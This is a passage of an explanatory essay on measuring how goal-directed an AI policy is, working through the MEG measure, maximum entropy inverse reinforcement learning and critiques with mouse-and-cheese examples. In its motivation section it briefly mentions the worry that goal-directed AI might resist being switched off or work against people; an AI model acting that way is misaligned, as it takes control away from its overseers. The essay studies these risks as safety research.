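# Measuring How Goal-Directed an AI Policy Is, and Which Reference Policies to Compare It With

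## What a measure of goal-directedness has to do

Goal-directedness means acting in ways that tend to bring about some outcome. Philosophers and psychologists apply the idea to people and animals. In artificial intelligence, it roughly distinguishes a program that plays to win from one that only produces moves. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to quantify it. Their measures take a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and compare it with reference policies. Some reference policies represent how something pursuing a goal would act, and others represent how something without a goal would act. Two measures can give different results for the same policy, and much of the difference comes from the choice of reference.

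### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses an example small enough to work by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on. It makes one move, left or right, and gets the cheese only if it moves towards it. If the mouse treats left and right alike, a single number describes its policy, the probability of moving towards the cheese, say 0.8.

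A utility function represents a candidate goal by assigning a number to each outcome. Let cheese be worth +1 and no cheese −1. The mouse's expected utility is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that never misses has an expected utility of 1, and one that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected utility of 0. The coin-tossing mouse follows the uniform policy, which picks every available action with equal probability.

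Longer tasks need a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions and transition probabilities in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, the corridor could have five squares, with the cheese at one end and a mouse that starts in the middle and has two moves. The state is the position of the mouse and the cheese, and the actions are moving one square left or right. The utility the mouse receives at each step is the reward, and the sum over steps is the return. If the reward is 1 for standing on the cheese and 0 everywhere else, a mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 at each step has an expected return of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

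Two more quantities come from information theory. Entropy measures how random a policy's choices are. For a policy π in a single situation it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

summed over the actions a, in units called nats. The mouse that goes for the cheese with probability 0.8 has an entropy of 0.50 nats. The coin-tosser has ln 2, or 0.69, and a mouse that never misses has 0.

Cross-entropy measures how badly a prediction fits. If an observer predicts action a with probability q(a) while the mouse follows π, the cross-entropy is −Σ π(a) ln q(a), the observer's average surprise. It is lowest when q equals π, where it equals the entropy of π. If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, an observer who predicts this has an average surprise of 0.50 nats per move, compared with 0.69 for one who predicts a coin toss.

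### The intentional stance

That comparison of two predictions is close to an older philosophical idea. In *The Intentional Stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. One can work from its physical parts and the laws of physics, or assume that it has a design and work from what each component is for. One can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the system as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what serves its desires given its beliefs. On Dennett's view, an observer may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior. The system does not need an internal component that corresponds to a desire, and Dennett was willing to apply the stance to a thermostat.

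The stance is useful for predicting AlphaGo, the Go program. Someone who assumes that AlphaGo is trying to win cannot predict its next move, but can predict that the move will not be terrible and that AlphaGo will probably win. Deriving the same predictions from the program's individual computations would be hopeless in practice. Similarly, assuming that the mouse wants the cheese lets us predict its behavior whether the cheese is on the left or the right, without a separate rule for each case.

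Dennett gave no formula, though. He suggested moving up to the intentional stance when it predicts better, but "better" could mean more accurately, with less computation, or some mixture of the two. He also didn't specify how many predictions must fail before we should stop attributing the goal. This matters because people adopt the stance so readily. Users became attached to ELIZA, an early chatbot, even though it had a very simple mechanical explanation: it spotted keywords and rephrased their remarks as questions. A formal measure has to specify the goal-based prediction and the alternative it must outperform.

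### Why AI safety researchers want a degree

Much of the recent interest goes back to a series of posts by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), he examined the argument that very intelligent AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and that if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will end up working against people. He called this the Misspecified Goal argument. It depends on the systems having goals, and Shah wanted to know what it means for a system to have one.

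Shah imagined two players of noughts and crosses. One searches ahead through the rules for the best move, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. Both make the same moves, yet only the first looks as if it is trying to win. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the searcher still plays optimally, but the table player loses to almost anyone. Shah concluded that ascribing a goal means predicting behaviour in new circumstances. The worry that an AI would resist being switched off is likewise a prediction about a situation it has not yet encountered.

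Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argued that a superintelligent system need not pursue a goal, although he thought it quite likely that economic pressure would produce goal-directed systems by default. Other designs he thought worth considering included a collection of AI services that each do a bounded job, and a system that follows instructions with enough common sense not to stop people from giving it new ones. In the discussion beneath the post, he said that a system that optimises a known utility function clearly has goals, while one that maximises no simple utility function does not. Between these he placed a system that optimises a utility function it is uncertain about and has to learn from a human, and he said he could not tell whether such a system has goals.

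A yes-or-no definition is of little use for such cases. Wei Dai, another participant in that discussion, gave a further reason to want a scale. Dai argued that goal-directed agents get economic efficiency "for free", so competition may push the alternatives to become more like them. If Dai is right, a developer who sets out to build something without long-term goals will need to check how goal-directed the product has become. MacDermott and colleagues propose their measure for similar uses, in evaluations of dangerous capabilities and in governance.

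In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goal-directedness. They doubted that treating it as a binary property would be useful, and left open whether degrees of it form a continuum or only a partial order, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked. They drew on this literature to propose five tests for any definition.

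- The candidate goals must be a narrower class than all utility functions, or something other than utility functions.
- The definition should supply explanations in terms of goals, and these should predict better, compared with mechanical explanations, as goal-directedness rises.
- More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their environment changes.
- More goal-directed systems should pursue goals over longer timescales.
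- More goal-directed systems should achieve their goals more efficiently, although being able to achieve them in many contexts matters only up to a minimal level.

The three reviewers presented these tests as a digest of other people's intuitions, without endorsing each one. The fourth test comes almost entirely from writers on AI risk, since Dennett would ascribe a goal even to something that looks only one step ahead. The last test distinguishes having little competence from having none. A weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one does, so losing to grandmasters is no evidence against the goal, but if a player has no competence at all, an observer has no evidence for the goal either. Shah, commenting on the reviewers' draft, thought that a definition based on explanation might capture what people mean by goals without helping much to understand AI risk, which was his reason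 for wanting a definition.

### Every policy is optimal for something

The first test exists because the most natural definition of a goal-directed system, one whose behaviour maximises some utility function, applies to every policy.

Every deterministic policy maximises some utility function. To construct one, let h be the history so far and a the next action, and set U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum possible. In this sense, a mouse that turns right wherever the cheese is perfectly maximises turning right, and a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises twitching.

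Giving a reward of 1 for each move that follows the policy may not make that policy optimal when episodes can end early. Suppose the policy sends the mouse through a trapdoor one square to the right, which ends the episode with a total reward of 1. A mouse that first steps left, scoring 0, and then follows the policy for the two moves back to the trapdoor gets 2. Giving no reward after the first departure from the policy fixes this. The mouse that steps left then gets 0, and the original policy is optimal again.

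Randomised policies are easier still, since a utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes all policies optimal, including the coin-tosser's. The 0.8 mouse's policy can only be optimal with this kind of indifference, because if moving towards the cheese were worth even slightly more than moving away, the best policy would do it every time.

Shah used the construction to argue against a popular inference from coherence arguments, that any sufficiently capable AI system will pursue goals. Coherence arguments hold that an agent must choose as if it maximised expected utility, or else do worse by its own standards. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* lays out Shah's objection in steps: all behaviour maximises some utility function, not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not imply being goal-directed.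 AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behaviour, since for any history there is a utility function that ranks it above all others.

Fernandez accepted the logic but thought it missed what matters, which is whether "it maximises this utility function" is the best and simplest explanation available. On his view, a utility function that restates the whole policy is no simpler than the policy. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argued against Shah's conclusion. Another reply is that people reward AI systems for results, so a system that ran in circles because it valued circular histories would not survive training. That may well be true, but it only concerns which utility functions real systems are likely to end up with. It doesn't refute the construction, and anyone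 who wants to measure goal-directedness still has to say which utility functions count. MacDermott and colleagues mention two ways to do so: define utility over variables that exclude the system's own actions, or penalise complicated utility functions.

### The four choices

Anyone designing a measure has to make four choices. The first is which candidate goals to allow, and it alone can determine whether a policy counts as goal-directed. For example, the mouse that always turns right finds the cheese half the time. If the candidate goals concern only whether it gets the cheese, it does no better than the coin-tosser. If they can also concern where it ends up, it perfectly achieves the goal of reaching the right-hand square. Neither set includes goals about the mouse's actions, so the precaution of excluding such goals doesn't help us choose between the two sets.

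Getting probabilities from a goal also requires a goal model, which is a set of reference policies describing how something pursuing the goal would act. The simplest goal model assumes perfect pursuit, so a single mistake by the 0.8 mouse rules it out. Allowing for some error helps, but the cross-entropy of the predictions for this mouse depends on how much error the model allows.

| Predicted probability of moving towards the cheese | Cross-entropy (nats) |
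|---|---|
| 0.5 (coin toss) | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 1 | infinite |

Two observers can watch the same mouse, with the same goal in mind, and disagree about whether it seeks cheese. If one expects a cheese-seeker to slip one time in ten, she will say that this mouse seeks cheese, because that assumption predicts its behavior better than the coin toss does, while an observer who expects one slip in a hundred will say that it does not.

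The coin toss in that table is a null policy, the reference policy that represents behaviour without a goal. Most measures use the uniform policy for this, but a different choice can reverse the result. For example, if the cheese lies to the right in four trials out of five and a clockwork mouse always turns right, the prediction "towards the cheese, with probability 0.8" has an average log loss of 0.50 nats per move, 0.19 lower than the coin toss. The prediction "always right" has a log loss of zero. The mouse therefore appears to seek cheese when compared with the uniform policy, but not when compared with a simple mechanical rule, which leaves nothing for a goal to explain.

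The remaining component is the score, the quantity the measure uses to compare the policy with its references. A mouse that always runs from the cheese has an expected utility of −1, the worst possible, so a score based on performance puts it at the bottom. But anyone who knows where the cheese is can predict the mouse's every move, so a score based on prediction may put it at the top.

With some scores, the null policy's result also depends on the environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scored agents on grids partly by per-action accuracy, the fraction of their moves that were optimal, and found that accuracy fell as the grids grew larger and the obstacles denser. On an open grid, a uniform random policy scores 50% when the goal is up and to the right, because two of the four moves are optimal, but only 25% when the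 goal is straight ahead. Obstacles can block one of two good moves, which lowers the random score, so part of a fall in accuracy may come from the layout rather than the agent.

Four families of measure make these choices differently. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, is how much better a goal's maximum entropy policies (the most random ones at each level of success) predict the behaviour than the uniform policy does. Agent-or-device measures compare explanations by goals with explanations by simple input-output rules, and favour the shorter description. Sampling measures compare how likely a policy is to result from optimising a random reward function with how likely it is to be drawn at random. Capability-conditioned measures place a system's performance on a scale from random behaviour to the best it could do with its abilities.

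## Maximum entropy policies as the model of a goal pursuer

To score a policy by prediction, an observer has to turn a goal into probabilities for actions. Different sets of probabilities can fit a mouse that wants cheese and gets it four times out of five. The mouse might move towards the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side it is on, or it might always move towards cheese on the left but only 60% of the time towards cheese on the right. Both policies have an expected utility of 0.6. MEG, which MacDermott and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, uses the principle of maximum entropy to choose between such predictions.

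### The least committed prediction

Under the maximum entropy principle, an observer adopts the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits the known facts, since any other choice adds an assumption that the facts don't support. MacDermott and colleagues present the principle as a form of Occam's razor. The even-handed mouse has an entropy of 0.50 nats per move. The left-biased mouse has an entropy of 0 when the cheese is on the left and 0.67 when it is on the right, which averages 0.34. An observer who knows only the success rate should therefore predict a success probability of 0.8 whichever side the cheese is on.

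*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) also gives a practical argument for the principle, in the form of a game. The observer announces her probabilities. An opponent then picks the true distribution from those that fit the known facts, and the observer's loss is her average surprise. Under fairly general conditions, she minimizes her worst-case loss by announcing the maximum entropy distribution.

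In the example of the two mice, an observer who predicts 0.8 on both sides has an expected loss of 0.50 nats per move, whichever mouse she is watching. If she instead predicts the behaviour of the left-biased mouse, her expected loss is only 0.34 nats if she is right. But if she is watching the even-handed mouse, it will eventually miss on the left, and her loss will be infinite because she gave that outcome zero probability. Grünwald and Dawid call a prediction with the same expected loss against every candidate an "equalizer rule". This property determines much of how MEG behaves.

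Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether to adopt the principle. They note that philosophers and statisticians have long disputed its rationale, that it can conflict with Bayesian updating, and that preparing for the worst case has its own problems. Using it to measure goal-directedness raises a further doubt, because a prediction that guards against the worst case among all mice with a given success rate may not describe how cheese-seeking mice usually behave.

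### One policy for every level of success

The maximum entropy principle requires a success rate as an input. MacDermott and colleagues want to count incompetent pursuers as well as perfect ones, so their goal model contains a policy for every level of success the environment allows.

They state their definitions for causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that mark the decisions, the chance events and the utilities in a causal model. MDPs are a special case. Call an expected utility u attainable if some policy achieves it. For each attainable u, Definition 3.1 takes all the policies whose expected utility is exactly u and keeps those with the highest entropy:

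Π(U, u) = argmax H(π), over policies π with E_π[U] = u.

The maximum entropy policy set Π(U) is the union of these sets over all attainable u. If a policy covers several decisions, H(π) is the sum of their expected entropies, each conditional on what the decision-maker could observe at the time.

If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, the mouse can attain any expected utility u from −1 to 1. For each u, the maximum entropy policy moves towards the cheese with probability (1 + u)/2, whichever side the cheese is on. The set of these policies therefore ranges from always moving away from the cheese (u = −1), through choosing a direction uniformly at random (u = 0), to always moving towards the cheese (u = 1).

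Definition 3.2 gives the score. Write a_t for the action at step t, s_t for what the decision-maker observes and |A_t| for the number of available actions. Then

MEG_U(π) = max over q in Π(U) of E_π[ Σ_t ( ln q(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/|A_t|) ) ].

The observer uses each policy in the set to predict π, measures how much that policy's average log-probability exceeds the uniform policy's, and keeps the largest difference.

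For the single-move mouse, every maximum entropy policy is soft-optimal, meaning that it favours better actions exponentially:

π_β(a | s) = exp(β E[U | a, s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β E[U | a′, s]).

The rationality parameter β is 0 for the uniform policy and infinite for the optimal one, and negative values favour worse actions. The probability of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). Setting this to 0.8 gives e^2β = 4, so β = ln 2. The expected log-probability of the mouse's moves is the observer's average surprise with the sign reversed. It is −0.50 under this policy and −0.69 under the uniform one, so the 0.8 mouse has a MEG of 0.19 nats. (The paper labels the fitted policy with 0.8, but by its own definition the label should be the expected utility, 0.6. This doesn't affect the score.) An infinite β best predicts a mouse that never misses. The expected log-probability of that mouse's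 moves is then 0, so its MEG is 0.69, which equals the β of the 0.8 mouse only by coincidence.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, each move multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-directed policy by a geometric average of e^0.19, or about 1.2. Twenty moves would typically favour that policy by nearly 50 to 1. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, each move doubles the odds.

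### More than one move

If there are further moves to come, the value of an action depends on what the mouse does next, and a mouse that errs now will probably err later as well. Theorem 5.1 of the MEG paper covers this case. In an MDP there is exactly one maximum entropy policy for each attainable expected utility, and it is again soft-optimal, with action values that allow for later errors. Working back from the last step, with U_t the utility received at step t, s′ the next state and V equal to 0 once the last step is over,

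Q_t(s, a) = E[ U_t + V_{t+1}(s′) | s, a ], and V_t(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(β Q_t(s, a)).

For positive β, V is a soft maximum. It is at least as large as the value of the best action, and the gap is larger when other actions are nearly as good.

In the corridor of five squares, the mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 at each step has an expected return of 0.64. There are four possible sequences of two moves, and only one succeeds. The maximum entropy policy with the same return gives the successful sequence a probability of 0.64 and each of the others 0.12. The mouse therefore moves towards the cheese with probability 0.76 on the first move and, if it does, 0.84 on the second. After a wrong first move, it can no longer reach the cheese, so the policy gives each direction a probability of 0.5.

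This policy's probabilities differ from the mouse's own, but no other policy in the set predicts the mouse's behaviour better. Its expected log-probability is −1.05, compared with −1.39 for two coin tosses, so the MEG is 0.34.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the problem of scale

Most of these methods come from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from demonstrations. The problem is underdetermined because many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, start from a list of features, such as how long the demonstrator spends on each kind of terrain. They look for a policy that matches the demonstrator's expected total for every feature and is otherwise as random as possible. This policy is soft-optimal for a weighted sum of the features, which they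 treat as the inferred reward function.

The word "causal" in their title means that the entropy of each action depends only on what the agent has seen so far. Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories instead would also count randomness in the environment. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Causal entropy also let Ziebart and colleagues extend the worst-case guarantee to sequential decisions.

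They tested the method on simulated mechanics diagnosing a car that wouldn't start. Each mechanic took the action that looked best after random noise was added to the actions' values. Their model predicted the mechanics' choices better than one based on how often each choice had occurred before, even with a tenth of the training data. This is some evidence that maximum entropy policies predict imperfect pursuers well, though the pursuers were synthetic and really were optimising something. The framework is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents and justifies the choice as "the least biased explanation of the data".

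MEG measures how well a given goal predicts a system's behavior, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers which goal the system has. Putting the utility function directly into the formula of Ziebart and colleagues, which amounts to fixing β at 1, would make the predictions depend on the scale of the utilities. This is because the size of the action values controls how random the policy is in their model. Doubling every utility makes the predicted policy less random, even though the doubled function represents the same preferences.

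The table compares this shortcut with MEG for two mice. Each entry is the gain over the coin toss, in nats.

| Mouse | U, with β = 1 | 2U, with β = 1 | MEG for U or 2U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never misses | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.19 |

Under the shortcut, doubling the utilities makes the perfect mouse look more interested in cheese. It makes the 0.8 mouse look less interested than a coin-tosser, because the sharper policy predicts a miss only one time in 55. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the problem with expected log-probabilities of −0.13 for U and −0.018 for 2U, alongside a MEG of 0.19. The log-probabilities are for the mouse that never misses, while the MEG is for the 0.8 mouse. The objection to the shortcut applies to both mice.

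MEG doesn't have this problem because it fits β separately for each utility function. Doubling U halves the best β, and the prediction stays the same.

### Three propositions

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties that they think any such measure should have.

Replacing U with aU + b, for any a other than 0, leaves the MEG of every policy unchanged (Proposition 3.1). A policy has expected utility u under the old function exactly when it has au + b under the new one. Grouping policies by expected utility therefore gives the same groups under both functions. The most random policy in each group is also the same, so the goal models and the scores are identical.

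Proposition 3.2 shows that MEG is at least 0 and at most Σ_t ln |A_t|. The lower bound holds because the goal model always includes the uniform policy, which is the most random way to achieve its own expected utility. The best prediction in the model therefore does at least as well as the uniform one. If the measured policy is itself uniform, no prediction can do better than the uniform one, and the score is exactly 0. The upper bound holds because a log-probability is at most 0, and the uniform policy's log-probabilities sum to −Σ_t ln |A_t|. A uniquely optimal policy reaches the upper bound. It must be deterministic, and it belongs to the goal model because no other policy does as well, so the model includes a prediction that assigns probability 1 to every action it takes.

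The upper bound grows with the number of decisions and the number of options. It is 0.69 for a single move left or right, 1.39 for two such moves, and 139 for a hundred moves in four directions. The paper considers this appropriate for a measure of evidence, because a larger problem gives more opportunity to observe goal-directedness. However, a score of 2 is then impossible in the first two cases and negligible in the third.

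By Proposition 3.3, MEG is 0 for any goal the system can't influence. If no decision has a causal path to the utility, every policy has the same expected utility, so the goal model contains only the most random policy, which is the uniform one.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, dispute what this zero means. They imagine a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every behaviour then scores 0, which is also the highest possible score. They argue that this shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, not that the mouse isn't looking for it. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves, and argue that whether the proposition covers this case depends on what counts as affecting the utility.

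The black hole is less of a problem than they suggest, because the proof only requires every policy to have the same expected utility. If the mouse ends up in the hole whatever it does, MEG is 0 however one draws the causal graph. Their objection about the empty grid is stronger, because a mouse that would run straight to any cheese put in front of it scores the same there as one that doesn't care about cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept this kind of limit in general terms, saying that MEG measures the evidence a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A developer shouldn't take a score of 0 as reassurance unless the system had a real chance to pursue the goal.

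### Computing the score

The goal model contains infinitely many policies, but in an MDP they differ only in β, so finding the best prediction means searching for a single number. If β changes slightly, the expected log-probability changes at the rate

E_π[U] − E_{π_β}[U],

which is the measured policy's expected utility minus the fitted policy's. When the measured policy does better than the fitted one, β is too low, and when it does worse, β is too high. The expected log-probability is also a concave function of β, so following the gradient upwards can't end at a merely local maximum. This gives the algorithm for a known utility function:

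1. Start with some value of β and choose a step size.
2. Compute the soft action values for this β, working back from the last step.
3. Form the soft-optimal policy from these values.
4. Find the gap between the expected utility of the measured policy and that of the soft-optimal one.
5. Add the gap, multiplied by the step size, to β.
6. Repeat from step 2 until β settles, then return the average gain in log-probability over the uniform policy.

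For the 0.8 mouse, the iteration starts at β = 0 with a step size of 1. The soft-optimal policy is then a coin toss with an expected utility of 0, which is 0.6 below the mouse's, so β rises to 0.6. At β = 0.6, the soft-optimal policy has an expected utility of 0.54, and the remaining gap of 0.06 raises β to 0.66. The next two values are 0.68 and 0.69, close to the exact answer, ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

For a mouse that never misses, the gap never reaches zero and β grows without limit. The score still converges, and at β = 3 it is already within 0.003 of the true value.

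The algorithm doesn't need a causal graph, but it needs an environment in which to run other policies, because steps 2 and 4 depend on what would happen under behaviour the system never shows. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation. An observer can estimate the average over the system's own behaviour from recorded runs, but can't compute MEG from recordings alone. They also warn that the computation may be intractable in high-dimensional settings, and they tried it only on small grids.

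### Equal success gives equal scores

The algorithm stops when the fitted policy has the same expected utility as the measured policy. The following derivation from MacDermott and colleagues' definitions shows a consequence of this stopping condition that they do not spell out.

Take an MDP and a soft-optimal policy π_β. By construction, the log-probability that it gives to an action is

ln π_β(a_t | s_t) = β ( Q_t(s_t, a_t) − V_t(s_t) ).

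Substitute the definition of Q_t, add up over all steps, and average over the behaviour of the measured policy π. Each V_{t+1} that enters through Q_t cancels against the V_{t+1} subtracted at the next step, since π acts in the same environment that the values assume. Only the first one survives:

E_π[ Σ_t ln π_β(a_t | s_t) ] = β E_π[U] − β E[V_1(s_1)].

The last term depends on β and the environment but not on π, so the expression depends on π only through π's expected utility. Gleave and Toyer obtain the same formula for inverse reinforcement learning.

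The formula holds for any policy in this environment, including π_β itself. With π_β in place of π, the left-hand side is −H(π_β), by the definition of entropy. At the fitted β, π and π_β have the same expected utility, so the right-hand side is the same for both. The expected log-probability of π's actions is then also −H(π_β), and

MEG_U(π) = H(uniform policy) − H(π_β).

This is Grünwald and Dawid's equalizer rule, extended to sequential decisions. The result holds in the limit for an optimal policy, where β is infinite.

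Two policies with the same expected utility therefore have the same MEG for that utility function, however differently they act. The left-biased mouse scores 0.19, the same as the even-handed one, although an observer who knew its habits could predict it much better. In the corridor of five squares, a mouse that always gets its first move right and then succeeds 64% of the time scores 0.34, and so does one that succeeds 80% of the time on each move.

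For a fixed task and a known goal, then, MEG is a rescaled measure of performance, and we can calculate a policy's score from its expected utility alone. This fits poorly with the idea that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, although one can defend it. If the only hypothesis is that the mouse wants cheese, with some degree of competence, that hypothesis doesn't explain a preference for the left, so the preference shouldn't raise the score.

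The rescaling does set random performance to zero and convert success into evidence, which accumulates slowly at first. Raising the mouse's success rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.02 nats, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.33.

The derivation assumes the exact average over the policy's behaviour, so the equality is only approximate with a finite number of recorded runs in a random environment. It also applies only to a single known utility function. When the observer has to search for the goal, two policies with the same return on one task can score differently.

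### Policies that do as badly as possible

Because Proposition 3.1 allows a to be negative, U and −U give every policy the same MEG. A mouse that always runs from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, the same as the mouse that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and defend it on the grounds that they are measuring how likely it is that the policy's performance is an accident, and consistently avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistently reaching it.

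They also concede that one might prefer to call such a policy negatively goal-directed, which could be done by multiplying the score by −1 when the policy does worse than the uniform one. They leave the sign out for simplicity. A later measure that Everitt helped to develop, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), gives random performance a score of 0 and anything worse a negative score, or "anti-goal-directedness".

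The signed version of MEG seems better for most purposes. It has the same magnitude as the unsigned version, so it still detects a system that reliably works against a goal, and its sign distinguishes that system from one that reliably serves the goal. An auditor who sees only an unsigned score of 0.69 for "keeps users safe" would have to look up the expected utility to find out whether the system works for or against that goal.

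### One optimal policy among many

A policy can achieve a goal perfectly without getting the maximum score. Suppose a mouse chooses among four exits and only one leads to cheese. If it always takes the right exit, its MEG is ln 4, or 1.39. If two exits lead to cheese, a mouse that always finds cheese has a MEG of ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69, because the maximum entropy policy with perfect success picks between the two good exits at random. The mouse's MEG is still 0.69 if it takes the same good exit every time.

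In the extreme case, where every exit has cheese, every policy is optimal and scores 0. This is sensible, because otherwise the constant utility function would make every policy maximally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues defend the intermediate cases similarly, arguing that the more policies do well at a goal, the less a policy's success is evidence of deliberate optimisation.

The effect appears in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. An optimal policy for each goal size scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, 21.4 for two squares, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four.

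They describe this as a decrease, which is right overall, but the last figure is higher than the one before it, and they don't explain why. The increase may come from the point at which the algorithm stopped, since it only approaches the score of an optimal policy, or the fourth square may have left fewer equally good routes. Random variation can't be the cause, because the known-utility calculation is deterministic.

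This property makes scores hard to compare between tasks. With four exits and one piece of cheese, a mouse that succeeds 85% of the time has a MEG of 0.80, while a mouse that never fails when there are two pieces has a MEG of 0.69. Ranking the mice by MEG is reasonable for comparing how much evidence each has given of wanting cheese, but misleading for comparing how single-mindedly each pursues it.

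The mouse that always takes the same one of two good exits may have a narrower goal than cheese, such as reaching that exit. Its policy is the only optimal one for that goal, so its MEG with respect to that goal is the full 1.39.

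## When the goal is unknown

In practice, unlike in the cases so far, the observer often won't know which goal to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects a content recommender of trying to influence its users' preferences but doesn't know in what way. They extend MEG to such cases by searching over many candidate goals and reporting the score of whichever goal predicts the behaviour best.

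### A class of goals

Definition 4.1 replaces the single utility function with a class of them, indexed by a parameter θ, and leaves the rest of the causal model unchanged. Definition 4.2 pools their goal models. For every utility function in the class and every expected utility it allows, the pool contains the most random policy. Definition 4.3 takes the best score:

MEG_class(π) = max over U in the class of MEG_U(π).

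An observer may be unable to write down a class either, and only suspect that the system cares about certain things. Definition 4.4 lets her name those things as target variables T. The class then contains every function that assigns a number to each combination of values of T.

If T records only whether the one-move mouse gets the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues count effectively three utility functions, since the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer to avoid it, or be indifferent. Any given policy scores the same under the first two, because MEG ignores the sign of the utility function, and indifference always gives 0. Searching over them therefore doesn't change the result, and the mouse that gets the cheese with probability 0.8 still scores 0.19.

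Other choices of T change the scores. The table gives the scores in nats for four mice when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

| Mouse | T = cheese obtained | T = final square | T = final square and cheese's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it with probability 0.8 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Left-biased (100% when it is on the left, 60% on the right) | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
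| Always moves right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A goal defined only over the final square can favour the left or the right, but not whichever side has the cheese. A mouse that always reaches the cheese ends up on each side half the time, so the best prediction in the middle column gives each side a probability of one half. Adding the cheese's location to T fixes this, even though the mouse has no influence over where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that follow instructions: the agent doesn't control the instruction, but an observer who leaves the instruction out of T will miss the goal of following it. At least one target variable must still be downstream of the decisions, or every policy scores 0.

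The left-biased mouse and the 0.8 mouse are equally successful, and they score the same when cheese is the only candidate goal. Their scores differ in the last column because the goal can now include a stronger preference for cheese on the left.

### Leaving out the system's own actions

If T includes both the system's actions and its observations, the class contains utility functions that reward a policy for doing what it does. Every deterministic policy is then the only optimal policy for some goal, so it gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They keep actions out of T and, in an MDP, use utility functions of the state.

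This precaution can fail because states often reveal actions. In the corridor, the mouse's final square shows which way it moved, so the last column of the table is in effect about the mouse's actions. Every mouse that follows a fixed rule scores 0.69 in that column.

A longer task shows how much the score depends on the form of the utility function. Suppose a mouse starts in the top left square of a two-by-two grid and makes four moves, each horizontal or vertical, going once round the grid clockwise. If utility can depend on the whole path, then following exactly this path is a candidate goal, and the mouse gets the maximum score of 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. Suppose instead that a goal gives each square a fixed value, which is added to the utility each time the mouse enters that square. The clockwise mouse enters each square once. On average, a mouse that moves at random does too, so the two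 have the same expected utility under every such goal, and the clockwise mouse scores 0.

This follows from the earlier result that policies with equal expected utility get equal scores. If utility is a sum of numbers attached to squares, then expected utility depends only on the expected number of visits to each square. Two policies with the same expected visits therefore have the same score for every goal in the class, and so the same maximum score. Whether the clockwise mouse should get 0 or 2.77 depends on whether going round in a circle can be a goal, which the observer decides when she chooses the class.

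### Pseudo-terminal goals

A system that pursues a goal usually has reason to control other variables along the way. To get the cheese, for example, the mouse must end up on the right square. But the right square changes from trial to trial, so even a mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 for goal-directedness toward the final square alone. Theorem 4.1 gives a condition under which the intermediate variables must score at least as high as the target.

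Let D be the decisions, T the target variables, and S some other variables. Suppose that S screens off D from T, which means that for anyone who knows S, the decisions carry no further information about T. Then

MEG_T(π) ≤ MEG_S(π).

To prove this, take any utility function U_T over T and give each value of S the average utility that follows it:

U_S(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) U_T(t).

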